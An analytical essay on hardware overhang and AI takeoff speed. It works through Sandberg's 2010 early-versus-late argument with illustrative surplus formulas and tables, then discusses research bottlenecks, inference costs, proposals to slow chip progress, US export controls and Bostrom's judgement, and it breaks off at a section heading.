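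A billionfold gain over forty years is a doubling every sixteen months, so the hardware had kept to Moore's law. It is harder to say what an "equally radical" gain in intelligence would have been. Chess at least has a standard measure, the Elo rating, on which a player 100 points ahead should beat the other 64% of the time. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, plotted the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onward and found an almost straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. Each 100 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.8, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in odds. How impressive the progress looks therefore depends on whether it is measured in ratings or in odds.

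The lack of a human-level AI by 2010 is firmer evidence, but it does little to show whether software was the obstacle. Moravec did not expect thousand-dollar hardware to match a brain until the 2020s, so someone who thought hardware was the limit would also have expected no human-level AI by 2010.

Sandberg attributed the slow progress to a serial bottleneck, in which each discovery must wait for the one before. Important algorithmic inventions are rare, and adding researchers does not produce proportionally more insights. Researchers must design and run each experiment and see the result before taking the next step. Ten thousand people working for a year, he suggested, probably cannot beat a thousand people working on the same problem for ten years. If he was right, AI would advance slowly, intermittently and perhaps unpredictably, however cheap computers became.

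Forethought's later parameter *p*, which measures how much faster research goes when more of it happens in parallel, suggests how strong such a bottleneck could be. At Forethought's median of 0.3, ten times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, and the twentyfold growth in computer science since 1970 would have sped up progress about two and a half times. These figures are only illustrative, because Forethought chose its value for automated AI research rather than the academic computer science of the 1970s.

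### The first AI with and without spare hardware

Sandberg linked the bottleneck to takeoff speed by assuming that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the amount of fast hardware its owners can give it, whether they use it to run the AI faster, make its mind more powerful or run more copies. He then asked how much hardware would exist when the first human-level AI appeared.

If hardware is the limit, the first AI should need nearly all the computing power researchers can afford. Sandberg imagined it running on the future equivalent of Google's servers or of Sequoia, a supercomputer IBM was building for the United States government. Such a project would have little computing power left to run more copies. The explosion could go no faster than the supply of new hardware, so at first it would grow "just" as Moore's law does.

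If software is the limit, the first AI arrives amid a hardware surplus, and the explosion can be sharp.

Sandberg did not put this into a formula, but a simple one shows how strongly the surplus depends on the date. The formula and its numbers are illustrations and do not come from the 2010 talk. Take a fixed budget. Suppose that:

- the hardware it buys today is *D* orders of magnitude (factors of ten) short of running one human-level AI at human speed;
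- hardware per dollar gains *g* orders of magnitude a year;
- researchers will find the software in *T* years.

When they find it, the surplus in orders of magnitude is

*gT* − *D*

or zero if that is negative. Let *D* be 3, so that today's hardware is a thousand times too weak, and let *g* be 0.2, which is a doubling about every eighteen months. The hardware then becomes sufficient after *D*/*g*, or fifteen years.

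| Software found after | Surplus in orders of magnitude | Copies the budget can run |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0 | 1 |
| 20 years | 1 | 10 |
| 30 years | 3 | 1,000 |
| 45 years | 6 | 1,000,000 |

Every five years of delay after year fifteen, when one copy becomes affordable, multiplies the number of copies by ten. This follows from the earlier doubling formula.

If researchers find the software in year fifteen, the budget will pay for one AI that year, ten in year twenty and a thousand in year thirty, assuming the early AIs have not sped up chipmaking. If they found it in year thirty instead, the budget would still pay for a thousand, but all of them would arrive within days, and people would not have had fifteen years to get used to them.

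If researchers find the software after ten years, *gT* − *D* is −1, which means the budget can run an AI at a tenth of human speed. Vinge had considered an artificial being that was "literally slow" in 1993, but thought it far-fetched. A project that spent ten times as much could buy the hardware for human speed five years sooner.

Few people would claim to know *T*. If the four dates in the table are equally likely, the average number of copies is about 250,000, and nearly all of that comes from the one-in-four chance of a 45-year wait. The risk of a sharp takeoff can therefore be considerable even for someone who thinks the software will probably come early.

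### Early and soft, or late and sharp

Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gentle takeoff, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth. If a lack of ideas is delaying AI, the hardware surplus grows with every decade that passes without a breakthrough. This conflicts with the common attitude that AI is less worrying if it is far off.

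The conclusion depends on how late the software arrives relative to the hardware, rather than on the calendar date. If a human-level AI needs a billion times more hardware than today's budget buys, *D* is 9 and the hardware becomes sufficient only after 45 years. Software found in year 45 would then meet no surplus, and the takeoff would be late and smooth. Yudkowsky, by contrast, guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 might run a human-level mind. If *D* is −3, so that the budget could already run a thousand copies, a breakthrough next year would be early and sharp. A late, smooth takeoff is also possible if hardware progress stops soon after one copy becomes affordable, since waiting longer would not increase the surplus.

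Sandberg's rule is still a reasonable default for someone who thinks that brain-scale computing is a few decades away and that chips will keep improving, which were the premises of the hardware argument he started from. But he had called the hardware forecast only "pretty plausible", and the amount of computing a mind needs was at least as uncertain.

Sandberg had doubts about slowing Moore's law, removing the software limits and starting with brain emulation. If the neuroscience got stuck, emulations could also arrive late, when there was already a surplus of hardware. He also considered building protective institutions, with researchers who recognise the risk and incentives that restrict the spread of the technology and limit arms races. He thought this would be very hard, because most groups would not expect the breakthrough and would have little reason to maintain extensive protections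 against it.

The institutions would be most useful when AI showed little progress apart from an occasional significant advance, because that pattern would suggest that software was limiting progress. Unfortunately, people would also be most likely to conclude from that pattern that they can ignore AI. Sandberg more modestly proposed checking the analysis, and he expected a new Oxford programme on technological change to study how machine intelligence improves.

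A serial bottleneck should also make software research hard to speed up. But the surplus grows exponentially with *T*, so even a modest acceleration would shrink it substantially. If *p* is 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes their work about 23% faster. They would find the software in a little over 24 years instead of 30, and the surplus would fall from a thousandfold to about 75-fold. The smaller surplus may or may not justify having fewer years to prepare.

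### The serial bottleneck after the breakthrough

The bottleneck that delays AI should also slow the first AIs' research. If ten thousand people cannot do ten years of research in one year, it is not obvious that ten thousand artificial researchers can. Sandberg assumed that effective intelligence grows in proportion to hardware, which is hard to reconcile with his evidence that a billionfold gain in hardware had produced a far smaller improvement. With *p* at 0.3, a thousand copies advance AI only eight times as fast as one, and a million copies about sixty times as fast.

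One reply is that developers could use some of their hardware to run the AI faster instead of running more copies. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, put speed first among four reasons to expect a rapid transition. A brain thinks at a fixed rate, but a program can move to faster hardware, and if AI is software-limited, there may already be enough hardware when it arrives to run it much faster than a human thinks. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person can finish a chain of thoughts in a hundredth of the time, even when each thought has to wait for the previous one.

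Thinking faster helps less with experiments that take a long time to run on a computer or in a laboratory. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, they cannot double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they must identify, install and test improvements over several rounds. Economists' usual models of research allow for diminishing returns but still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, thinks this is implausible. He proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for dividing work among researchers and combining their results.

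The usual models have two unknowns, which are how quickly ideas get harder to find and how strongly progress responds to more research. A third is how quickly the technology for working in parallel improves. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual forecast of an explosion stands. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which of these holds.

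Artificial researchers would have some advantages over Sandberg's ten thousand people. They can start with identical knowledge and exchange code and experimental logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain in coordination when they replace humans. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

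For the 2010 argument, this means that increasing the surplus beyond a certain size may not speed up research any further. If an AI project can usefully employ only ten thousand researchers at once, it will advance no faster with enough hardware for a million. In the table above, a breakthrough in year 30 would then be more abrupt than one in year 15, but one in year 45 would be only somewhat more abrupt than one in year 30. The additional copies could still do other work, such as writing software for customers or attacking computer networks, which is easier to divide among many workers than a chain of discoveries.

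### Software that depends on hardware

The formula treats *T* as independent of the hardware. Sandberg's own examples show that it is not entirely so, since faster computers had let researchers use larger datasets and evolve new algorithms. A recent model makes the dependence explicit. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which is separate from Forethought's paper of nearly the same name, the quality of algorithms, *A*, improves according to

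d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^*φ* · *F*(*K*, *L*)^*λ*

Here *K* is the computing power available for research and *L* is the amount of intellectual labour. *F* combines them into research effort, and doubling both doubles the effort. *θ* sets the overall pace, *φ* determines whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and *λ* accounts for researchers hindering each other.

If labour can easily replace computing, researchers can find the software on weak machines and the 2010 argument holds. If it cannot, *T* falls as hardware improves. In the most extreme case, the ideas come only from experiments that use *x* orders of magnitude more computing than one copy of the finished AI needs. The software then appears exactly when hardware reaches that level, so the surplus is *x* whatever *g* is. A late breakthrough would then be no more abrupt than an early one, because it would be late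 only if hardware had improved slowly.

The record since 2010 suggests that hardware mattered more than Sandberg's summary implied. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), Shulman said that spending on computers to train big models was what was "really off-trend" in recent AI. He added that extra computing gives developers more than additional copies of an existing AI, because they can also use it to train a larger one. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, three and a half times the rate in the table, and much of it comes from larger budgets. The talk contrasted slow ideas with steadily improving chips, but left out the possibility that people would respond to promising ideas by spending vastly more on chips.

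This makes it hard to divide a delay into a hardware part and a software part, as the formula requires. Ideas still matter, because programs often need new algorithms to benefit from more hardware, even a billionfold increase.

### Cheaper copies after the breakthrough

If the first human-level AI arrived with only enough hardware for one copy, its developers would have a strong incentive to make it run on less. Each improvement would free hardware for more copies, creating a surplus after the breakthrough even though none had existed before.

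Such savings have recently come very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a narrower estimate from a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. They found that the price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

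If the cost of a human-level AI fell at that rate, hardware that ran one copy would run thirteen after a year, about 170 after two, and more than a thousand after two years and eight months. Moore's law alone would take fifteen years to reach a thousand. The thirteenfold figure already includes cheaper hardware, so combining it with Moore's law would count those gains twice.

Sandberg was therefore probably wrong to expect a hardware-limited explosion to begin at the pace of Moore's law. Nearly three years is still much longer than the few days that copying takes, so an early takeoff would be softer than one that began with a thousandfold hardware surplus. But people would have years to adapt, rather than the decades that the 2010 argument seemed to imply. The developers may also have made many of these savings already to get the first AI to run on affordable machines, in which case the price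 would fall more slowly.

### Training one AI and running many

A more serious problem for the hardware-limited case is that training an AI takes much more computing than running one copy. Sandberg reasonably expected the first AI to use nearly all the computing its makers could afford, but he expected it to use that much while running.

Published estimates allow a rough calculation of how many copies the training hardware could run. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, starts with the hardware OpenAI used to run its models, which was equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips and could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Epoch combined this with a second estimate, based on the number of messages users received,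 and arrived at about 19 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch converted tokens into workers in two ways. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a human one. On software tasks that take a person an hour, the model used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which would make the same output equal to that of between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. These estimates apply only to tasks the AI could already do, and GPT-5 could not do everything a human employee does.

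The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the run lasted a hundred days, its hardware performed 5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, half as many as OpenAI used to run models. At the same conversion rate, that would support about 3.5 million digital workers. The comparison mixes two companies' models, and chips usually complete fewer operations when running a model than when training one, so one million may be a fairer guess. Forethought estimated about the same number of copies from different assumptions.

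The early writers would more likely have compared the hardware with a brain. Epoch notes that if each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would support only about 100,000 workers. Even this estimate does not support the idea that the first AI would barely fit on its developer's machines.

Suppose training takes 10^*M* times as much hardware as running one copy. Human-level AI arrives when both the training method and the hardware for training are ready, and the surplus on arrival is *gT* − *D* or *M*, whichever is larger. The table below keeps *D* at 3 and *g* at 0.2, and compares an AI that needs no extra hardware for training with one for which *M* is 6.

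| Software ready after | AI arrives, without costly training | Copies | AI arrives, with *M* = 6 | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | Year 15 | 1 | Year 45 | 1,000,000 |
| 30 years | Year 30 | 1,000 | Year 45 | 1,000,000 |
| 45 years | Year 45 | 1,000,000 | Year 45 | 1,000,000 |
| 60 years | Year 60 | 1,000,000,000 | Year 60 | 1,000,000,000 |

When training takes a lot of compute, finding the method early no longer means starting with a single copy of the AI. In the first two cases the developers have to wait for hardware, and in the first three they have a million copies as soon as the AI arrives. A late discovery can still make the takeoff sharper, as in the last row.

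The objection applies to AI that learns through a long training run, but not to a program that researchers wrote by hand or to an emulation of a brain that has already done its learning. It also assumes that a trained AI needs little computing to run, which may not be true of the first one to reach human level. Developers can improve a model's answers by having it do much more computing on each task. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if performance depends on this, a developer can run fewer copies of each new model at once, and the first human-level systems will cost more. The best-performing system might use many orders of magnitude more computing than weaker ones.

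This is probably the best defence of Sandberg's soft takeoff. If the first human-level AI used a thousand times as much computing on each task as GPT-5, there would be 3,500 workers instead of 3.5 million. If it used a hundred thousand times as much, there would be 35. But if prices kept falling at the recent rate, they would offset the thousandfold increase in less than three years.

Developers may also prefer to use the hardware for something else. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* questions the common assumption that a company will train an artificial researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies on the same machines. According to the article, cloud companies will use most of their new hardware to serve customers and little for research experiments. A company that wanted a better AI would also need computing power to train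 it. These are good reasons to expect fewer than a million artificial researchers working on AI itself, but a company that used 99% of its machines for other purposes could still run ten thousand.

### The two cases today

AI looks hardware-limited in 2026 in one respect, which is that developers and cloud companies buy about as much computing as they can. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion on capital projects that year and more than a trillion dollars in 2027. Little of this hardware sits idle awaiting a breakthrough. Conditions were somewhat different in the 1990s, when, as *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) recalls, the World Wide Web spread fast because many homes and offices already had computers and modems. Ordinary equipment that people already have can help a new technology reach them quickly, even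 when there are no spare machines to run it.

The world could nevertheless run a very large number of copies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the chips in existence at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a large open model, depending on how much text each request involves. Epoch puts the speed of human thought at about eight tokens a second, so this output would equal between 60 million and 2.4 billion continuous streams of thought. A report by Jason Li, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents at once for the leading models, and billions for efficient open ones.

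The capacity to run AI agents is also growing faster than the chips alone would allow. It grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Under the table's assumptions, Moore's law contributes a factor of 1.6 a year.

A leading developer could run still more copies on computers outside its own data centres. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. But the remainder is shrinking relative to the developers' own computing power. OpenAI's grew about seventeenfold in two years, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that once the top developers hold a much larger share, their growth will depend more closely on how fast factories can make chips.

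Some forecasters expect the surplus computing to be used to run AIs faster as well as to run more copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to use 6% of its computing to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at fifty times human thinking speed. That would be the work of fifty million people thinking at normal speed. The forecast depends on large gains in algorithmic efficiency.

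In the 2010 argument, there are no useful AI workers before the breakthrough. Today, developers already run millions of copies of less capable systems, and they can replace these with a better model on the same machines within days. If each model is only a little better than the last, a takeoff can be gradual whether it happens early or late, even though the number of copies is huge from the start. But if one model suddenly becomes able to do AI research without human help, a developer could have a million such researchers almost at once, even though it had always been short of chips until then.

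## What slowing or speeding hardware would do

Sandberg's comparison of early and late breakthroughs varied the date of the software and left the pace of hardware alone. A hardware policy does the reverse. The surplus on arrival is still *gT* − *D* orders of magnitude, where *g* is hardware's yearly gain, *T* the wait for the software and *D* today's shortfall in hardware. With *D* at 3, different values of *g* give these results:

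| *g* | Computing per dollar doubles every | If the software takes 30 years | If the software takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 years | 1 copy in year 30 | 1 copy in year 30 |
| 0.2 | 18 months | 1,000 copies in year 30 | 1 copy in year 15 |
| 0.3 | 1 year | 1,000,000 copies in year 30 | 1 copy in year 10 |

Faster hardware enlarges the surplus if software is the bottleneck, and brings AI forward if hardware is. If the software takes thirty years, raising *g* from 0.2 to 0.3 does not change when AI arrives, but it increases the number of copies from a thousand to a million. If the software takes only ten years, AI arrives when the hardware is ready, and the same speed-up moves that date from year 15 to year 10, with no surplus in either case.

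Hardware also keeps improving after AI arrives. A budget that buys one copy of the AI on arrival will buy ten a decade later if *g* is 0.1, a hundred if *g* is 0.2 and a thousand if *g* is 0.3. Faster hardware progress therefore makes the transition steeper as well as earlier, even when it leaves no surplus.

These values of *g* are realistic. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) put the long-run trend at a tenfold gain every four years, which makes *g* 0.25, but found that the recent trend had slowed to a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, which makes *g* 0.06 to 0.1. Over thirty years, the faster trend would give about 30,000 copies and the slower ones at most one. Hardware progress had slowed, without any policy to slow it, by as much as an advocate of slower hardware could reasonably have asked for.

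*D* was just as uncertain. AI Impacts compared the price of computing with the cost of human work, roughly $100 an hour. It estimated that the hardware of 2017 was anywhere from seven times better than a human-level AI would need to about 430 times too weak. It gave a 30% chance that hardware could already match the brain for what human work costs, and a 25% chance that this would happen only after 2040. A government that wanted to use hardware policy against an overhang could not have known whether one had already begun.

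### When faster hardware would shrink the surplus

So far the wait *T* has stayed fixed while *g* changed. But better hardware may help researchers find the software, in which case a higher *g* shortens *T*. The surplus then shrinks only if the product *gT* falls. For small changes, *T* must fall by a larger percentage than *g* rises. For a larger change, such as a rise in *g* from 0.2 to 0.3, a thirty-year wait must fall to less than twenty years.

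This condition is harder to meet than it looks. *gT* is the total improvement in hardware between now and the discovery, so faster hardware progress reduces it only if researchers find the software on weaker machines than they would have used with slower progress, which would be odd.

In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) described how hardware can speed up the search for software. Faster machines let researchers run more experiments, and more kinds of experiment, in a given time. The table below shows how this could affect the surplus. It assumes that the discovery takes a fixed total amount of research, and that the pace of research depends on how good the hardware is at the time. The figures are illustrative, and *D* is still 3.

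| Effect of tenfold better hardware on the pace of research | *g* = 0.1 | *g* = 0.2 | *g* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 30, 1 copy | Year 30, 1,000 copies | Year 30, 1,000,000 copies |
| Twice as fast | Year 50, 100 copies | Year 30, 1,000 copies | Year 22, 3,800 copies |
| Ten times as fast | Year 57, 500 copies | Year 30, 1,000 copies | Year 21, 1,500 copies |
| Discovery is impossible below a certain level of hardware and immediate above it | Year 60, 1,000 copies | Year 30, 1,000 copies | Year 20, 1,000 copies |

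The more research depends on hardware, the less a faster *g* adds to the surplus, but it never makes the surplus smaller. When hardware improves quickly, researchers spend less time at each level of it. They get less done at each level, and so they reach the discovery at a higher one. In symbols, let *u* be the improvement in hardware so far, in orders of magnitude, and *f*(*u*) the pace of research at that level. Researchers find the software when

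(1/*g*) ∫₀^(*gT*) *f*(*u*) d*u*

reaches the required total. A larger *g* makes the first factor smaller, so the integral must be larger, and *gT* has to rise. The last row of the table is the limiting case, in which *gT* stays the same.

Fast growth would therefore have to help in some way that does not depend on the level of the hardware. It might attract people and money to AI software because investors expect still better chips soon. To break even when *g* rises from 0.2 to 0.3, research at each level of hardware would have to go one and a half times as fast as it otherwise would. With Forethought's median value for how well research can be divided among people, that takes about four times as many researchers. A boom might attract that many, but this would be a weak reason to subsidise chips, because a government could pay the researchers directly.

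*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) provides some evidence for the last row of the table. It models the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In this model, if computing power grows half as fast, so does the length of task. AI then takes twice as long to reach any given length, but reaches it at the same level of hardware. The model treats computing for experiments as the input to better algorithms, an assumption the paper concedes is contestable.

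*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points towards the top of the table. It catalogued past algorithmic improvements, counted how many would have been possible under various limits on computing, and concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This may understate the role of hardware, since an idea that takes little computing to develop may have come from someone who had run many larger experiments.

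Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily researchers and computing can replace each other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their measure is zero when neither input can replace the other, and above 1 when they replace each other easily. It was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, and about zero when they counted only experiments close in size to the largest models.

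The second result seems to suggest that hardware sets the pace of research, but even then faster chips might not help much. If the largest models grow as fast as the computing available for research, a company can run no more experiments of that size than before. The authors also had to assume that every company always spent a third as much on research computing as on training, and their data can't show which row is right.

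### Hardware and software as substitutes

In the formula *gT* − *D*, researchers either have the software or lack it. Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts, instead described a trade-off between hardware and software in *Superintelligence 27*, a March 2015 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. People with endless hardware can get by with worse algorithms, and better algorithms reduce the hardware they need. She drew this as indifference curves, a tool from economics, with each curve joining the combinations of hardware and software that would play the board game Go equally well.

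On this picture, human-level AI arrives when combined progress in hardware and software reaches the human-level curve. Faster hardware brings the date forward because cruder software is then good enough. Suppose today's best software would need a million times more computing than the budget buys, a gap of six orders of magnitude, and better algorithms cut this requirement by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. If *g* is 0.2, hardware and software together gain 0.3 orders of magnitude a year and close the gap in year 20. If *g* is 0.3, they close it in year 15.

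In both cases the first AI uses all the computing the budget can buy, so there is no surplus when it arrives. But in the faster case the algorithms have had five fewer years to improve, so each copy needs about three times as much computing. Later software improvements could recover that threefold difference without new machines. Faster hardware therefore still leaves more room for a jump after the first AI arrives.

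Brundage cites a 2013 study by Grace, which found that in several fields better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to performance as better hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* finds that Stockfish, a modern chess program, can play as well on a 1994 desktop computer as Deep Blue did in 1997. The paper estimates that the gain from modern algorithms is equivalent to having about 100 times more computing power. In that sense, there was a large surplus of chess hardware in 1997 that nobody knew how to use. Chess programs built on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow machines, so the effect of slower hardware depends on the kind of software.

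If hardware and software could always substitute smoothly for each other, nobody with ample hardware would wait decades for an idea, because they could use brute force instead. A hardware surplus builds up before human-level AI arrives only if the tradeoff curve has a corner, meaning that below some quality of software no realistic amount of hardware is enough. In *Research topic*, AI Impacts asked which of these holds for human-level AI and noted that the question had received almost no attention. It also listed ways the curves might mislead, for example that hardware and software may not be measurable enough to compare, and that performance may depend heavily on training data.

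Neither version gives a good argument for speeding up hardware to avoid an overhang, and none of the main texts from 2008 to 2016 makes one. Brundage described the mechanism such an argument would need, but used it to call for better models of AI progress. The closest argument came later, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), which suggests that large, well-funded AI teams might invest heavily in hardware so that one of them, rather than a small team, would be first to build superintelligence. The paper adds that this could leave less time to make AI safe, and that slowing hardware down might be better.

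### Proposals to slow hardware

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg mentioned slowing Moore's law only in a parenthesis, before asking who would want to. He did not say how anyone might do it.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen took up that practical question with a different aim in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), asking whether regulation could delay brain emulation relative to AI written from scratch. Estimates of the computing that an emulation needs ran from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations a second, while well-designed AI might need far less, so slower hardware would make AI more likely to come first. Gwern said it was contentious whether this was desirable and examined only whether it was feasible. Sandberg, by contrast, hoped to bring emulation forward, so even if the two had agreed to slow down chips, they would have disagreed about which technology should come first.

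Gwern argues that regulating chip makers would be feasible because factories are so expensive that a regulator would have only a few firms to deal with. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. By 2015 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was planning one for about $26 billion, roughly what the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars. Twenty manufacturers made chips with features of 130 nanometres, an old generation, but only five made the 20 to 22 nanometre chips that were the most advanced in 2012.

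Gwern argued that if regulation drove chip production into smaller, scattered factories, that shift would itself raise prices and slow progress, because chips become cheap only when produced on a huge scale. Secret factories also seemed unlikely, because a large plant uses tens of megawatts of electricity and a great deal of very pure water. A government could start mildly, by withholding research subsidies, and then move on to regulation and fines.

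Gwern pointed out that nobody had seriously tried to stop Moore's law, so its long record does not show that it is unstoppable. Governments had subsidised chip research for decades, during and after the Cold War, and the main producing countries had been at peace. States have abandoned useful technologies before, as Japan did with firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns.

Gwern also took the harms of slowing hardware seriously. More expensive computing would hurt poor countries and makers of cheap devices, and slower economic growth leads to deaths. This makes Sandberg's question harder to answer. The few countries able to slow the industry also profit most from it, and they would have to accept a certain loss now to reduce a disputed risk decades later. The industry's concentration in those countries makes regulation easier to enforce but gives their governments no additional reason to want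 it.

Later writers on AI policy considered enforcement. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes computing power as perhaps the easiest major input to AI for governments to adjust verifiably. It discusses a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all of the leading chips to control how fast they come into use. If the aim were to avoid an overhang, governments would have to manage the reserve carefully, because unused chips are themselves surplus hardware.

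### Slowdowns that end early or start late

A temporary slowdown helps only if hardware has not caught up by the time the software is ready. In the case with a thousand copies in year 30, if hardware stops improving for five years and then resumes its old pace, it stays permanently one order of magnitude behind the old trend, and the budget pays for a hundred copies. If hardware returns to the old trend before year 30, the budget pays for a thousand copies again. The worst time for hardware to catch up is just after the breakthrough, because the number of copies would rise tenfold on top of any improvements the new AIs were making to themselves.

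A catch-up is more likely if regulators hold back chip production while engineers keep designing better chips, because the designs pile up. Gwern looked for a catch-up in the hard drive market after floods in Thailand in October 2011 hit a region with about a quarter of the world's manufacturing capacity for drives. Storage per dollar had been doubling every year, and on that trend three terabytes should have cost about $50 in March 2012. The cheapest drive of that size cost $200 that month and still cost $130 in August 2013. Gwern forecast 79 gigabytes per dollar for August 2014, even assuming no catch-up, but the actual figure was 33.

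So an interruption can have lasting effects. The floods may not explain all of the effects in this case, since mergers had left only three manufacturers and buyers were moving from desktop computers to tablets. Buyers of AI chips in the 2020s have been far more eager, and would presumably pay for a quick recovery.

The later a hardware slowdown starts, the less it reduces the surplus, because machines that people have already bought do not disappear. In the same example, halting hardware progress in year 15 leaves enough hardware to run one copy when the software arrives in year 30. A halt in year 20 leaves enough for ten, and a halt in year 25 leaves enough for a hundred. This is a problem for Sandberg's suggestion, because much of the surplus would already exist by the time a long stagnation had convinced anybody to act.

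Pausing AI research while chips keep improving has the opposite effect, because it lengthens *T* and does not change *g*. In the example, a five-year pause in software research alone multiplies the surplus by ten, while pausing hardware as well leaves the surplus unchanged. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes this effect in a model of a single leading AI company. The company's computing power grows whatever it does, so if it slows or pauses research on more capable AI, it reaches each later level of ability with more computing power than it otherwise would.

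*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates how a pause changes the total risk when the company passes later milestones faster afterwards. In the paper's main example, a pause lowers the risk if it begins before month 12.8 of the takeoff and raises it if it begins later. The earlier pause helps partly because the company then spends less time at the later stages. This benefit assumes that the danger of each month rises only in proportion to the speed of progress. If danger rises faster than speed, the faster progress after the pause could do more harm than the pause did good, which is a form of the overhang worry.

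### Export controls as a test

Since 2012 governments have shown that they can restrict the supply of chips, at least to other countries. The United States limits sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They thought the controls would probably stop Huawei from catching up by 2030. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. It had about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest in the United States, and they expected it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

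This supports Gwern's view that a concentrated industry gives regulators leverage. The controls also had gaps that took years to close. Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in other countries, and Washington did not issue a rule aimed at that practice until 16 November 2026, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Tencent and Alibaba then warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

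Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) thought tighter US rules would reduce China's access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to speed up its own chipmaking. If China succeeds, the industry will be less concentrated, and a later attempt to slow it everywhere will need the agreement of one more government.

The larger limitation for the overhang argument is that the controls change who gets the chips but have not stopped the total from growing 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI also found that spending on computing was rising about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. An overhang can appear wherever the hardware is, so slower growth in one country does little to prevent it. To lower *g* worldwide, the United States and its allies would have to restrict their own companies as they have restricted China's.

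The controls could even create an overhang within China. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation* concluded that the controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because many improvements need little computing. If that is right, Chinese developers may keep up in software while they fall behind in hardware. If the controls then ended suddenly, they could buy much of the hardware they had gone without within a year or two, and they would already have software that could use it.

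## Bostrom's judgement on faster hardware

Faster hardware would probably create a larger surplus, but it might also bring AI sooner and change who builds it and which methods they use. Bostrom (2014) weighed these effects in about two pages of *Superintelligence* and tentatively concluded that faster hardware progress is undesirable from what he called the impersonal perspective. This perspective counts all future people equally, including those who will exist only if things go well. He thought faster hardware seemed desirable from the person-affecting perspective, which considers only people who already exist or will exist whatever anyone decides.

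The two verdicts differ because extinction counts for more on the impersonal view. On that view, the loss includes the lives of everyone who could have come later, so even a small rise in the probability of extinction can outweigh large benefits to people now alive. Bostrom therefore asked mainly how faster hardware would change existential risk.

### The objection that the technology will come anyway

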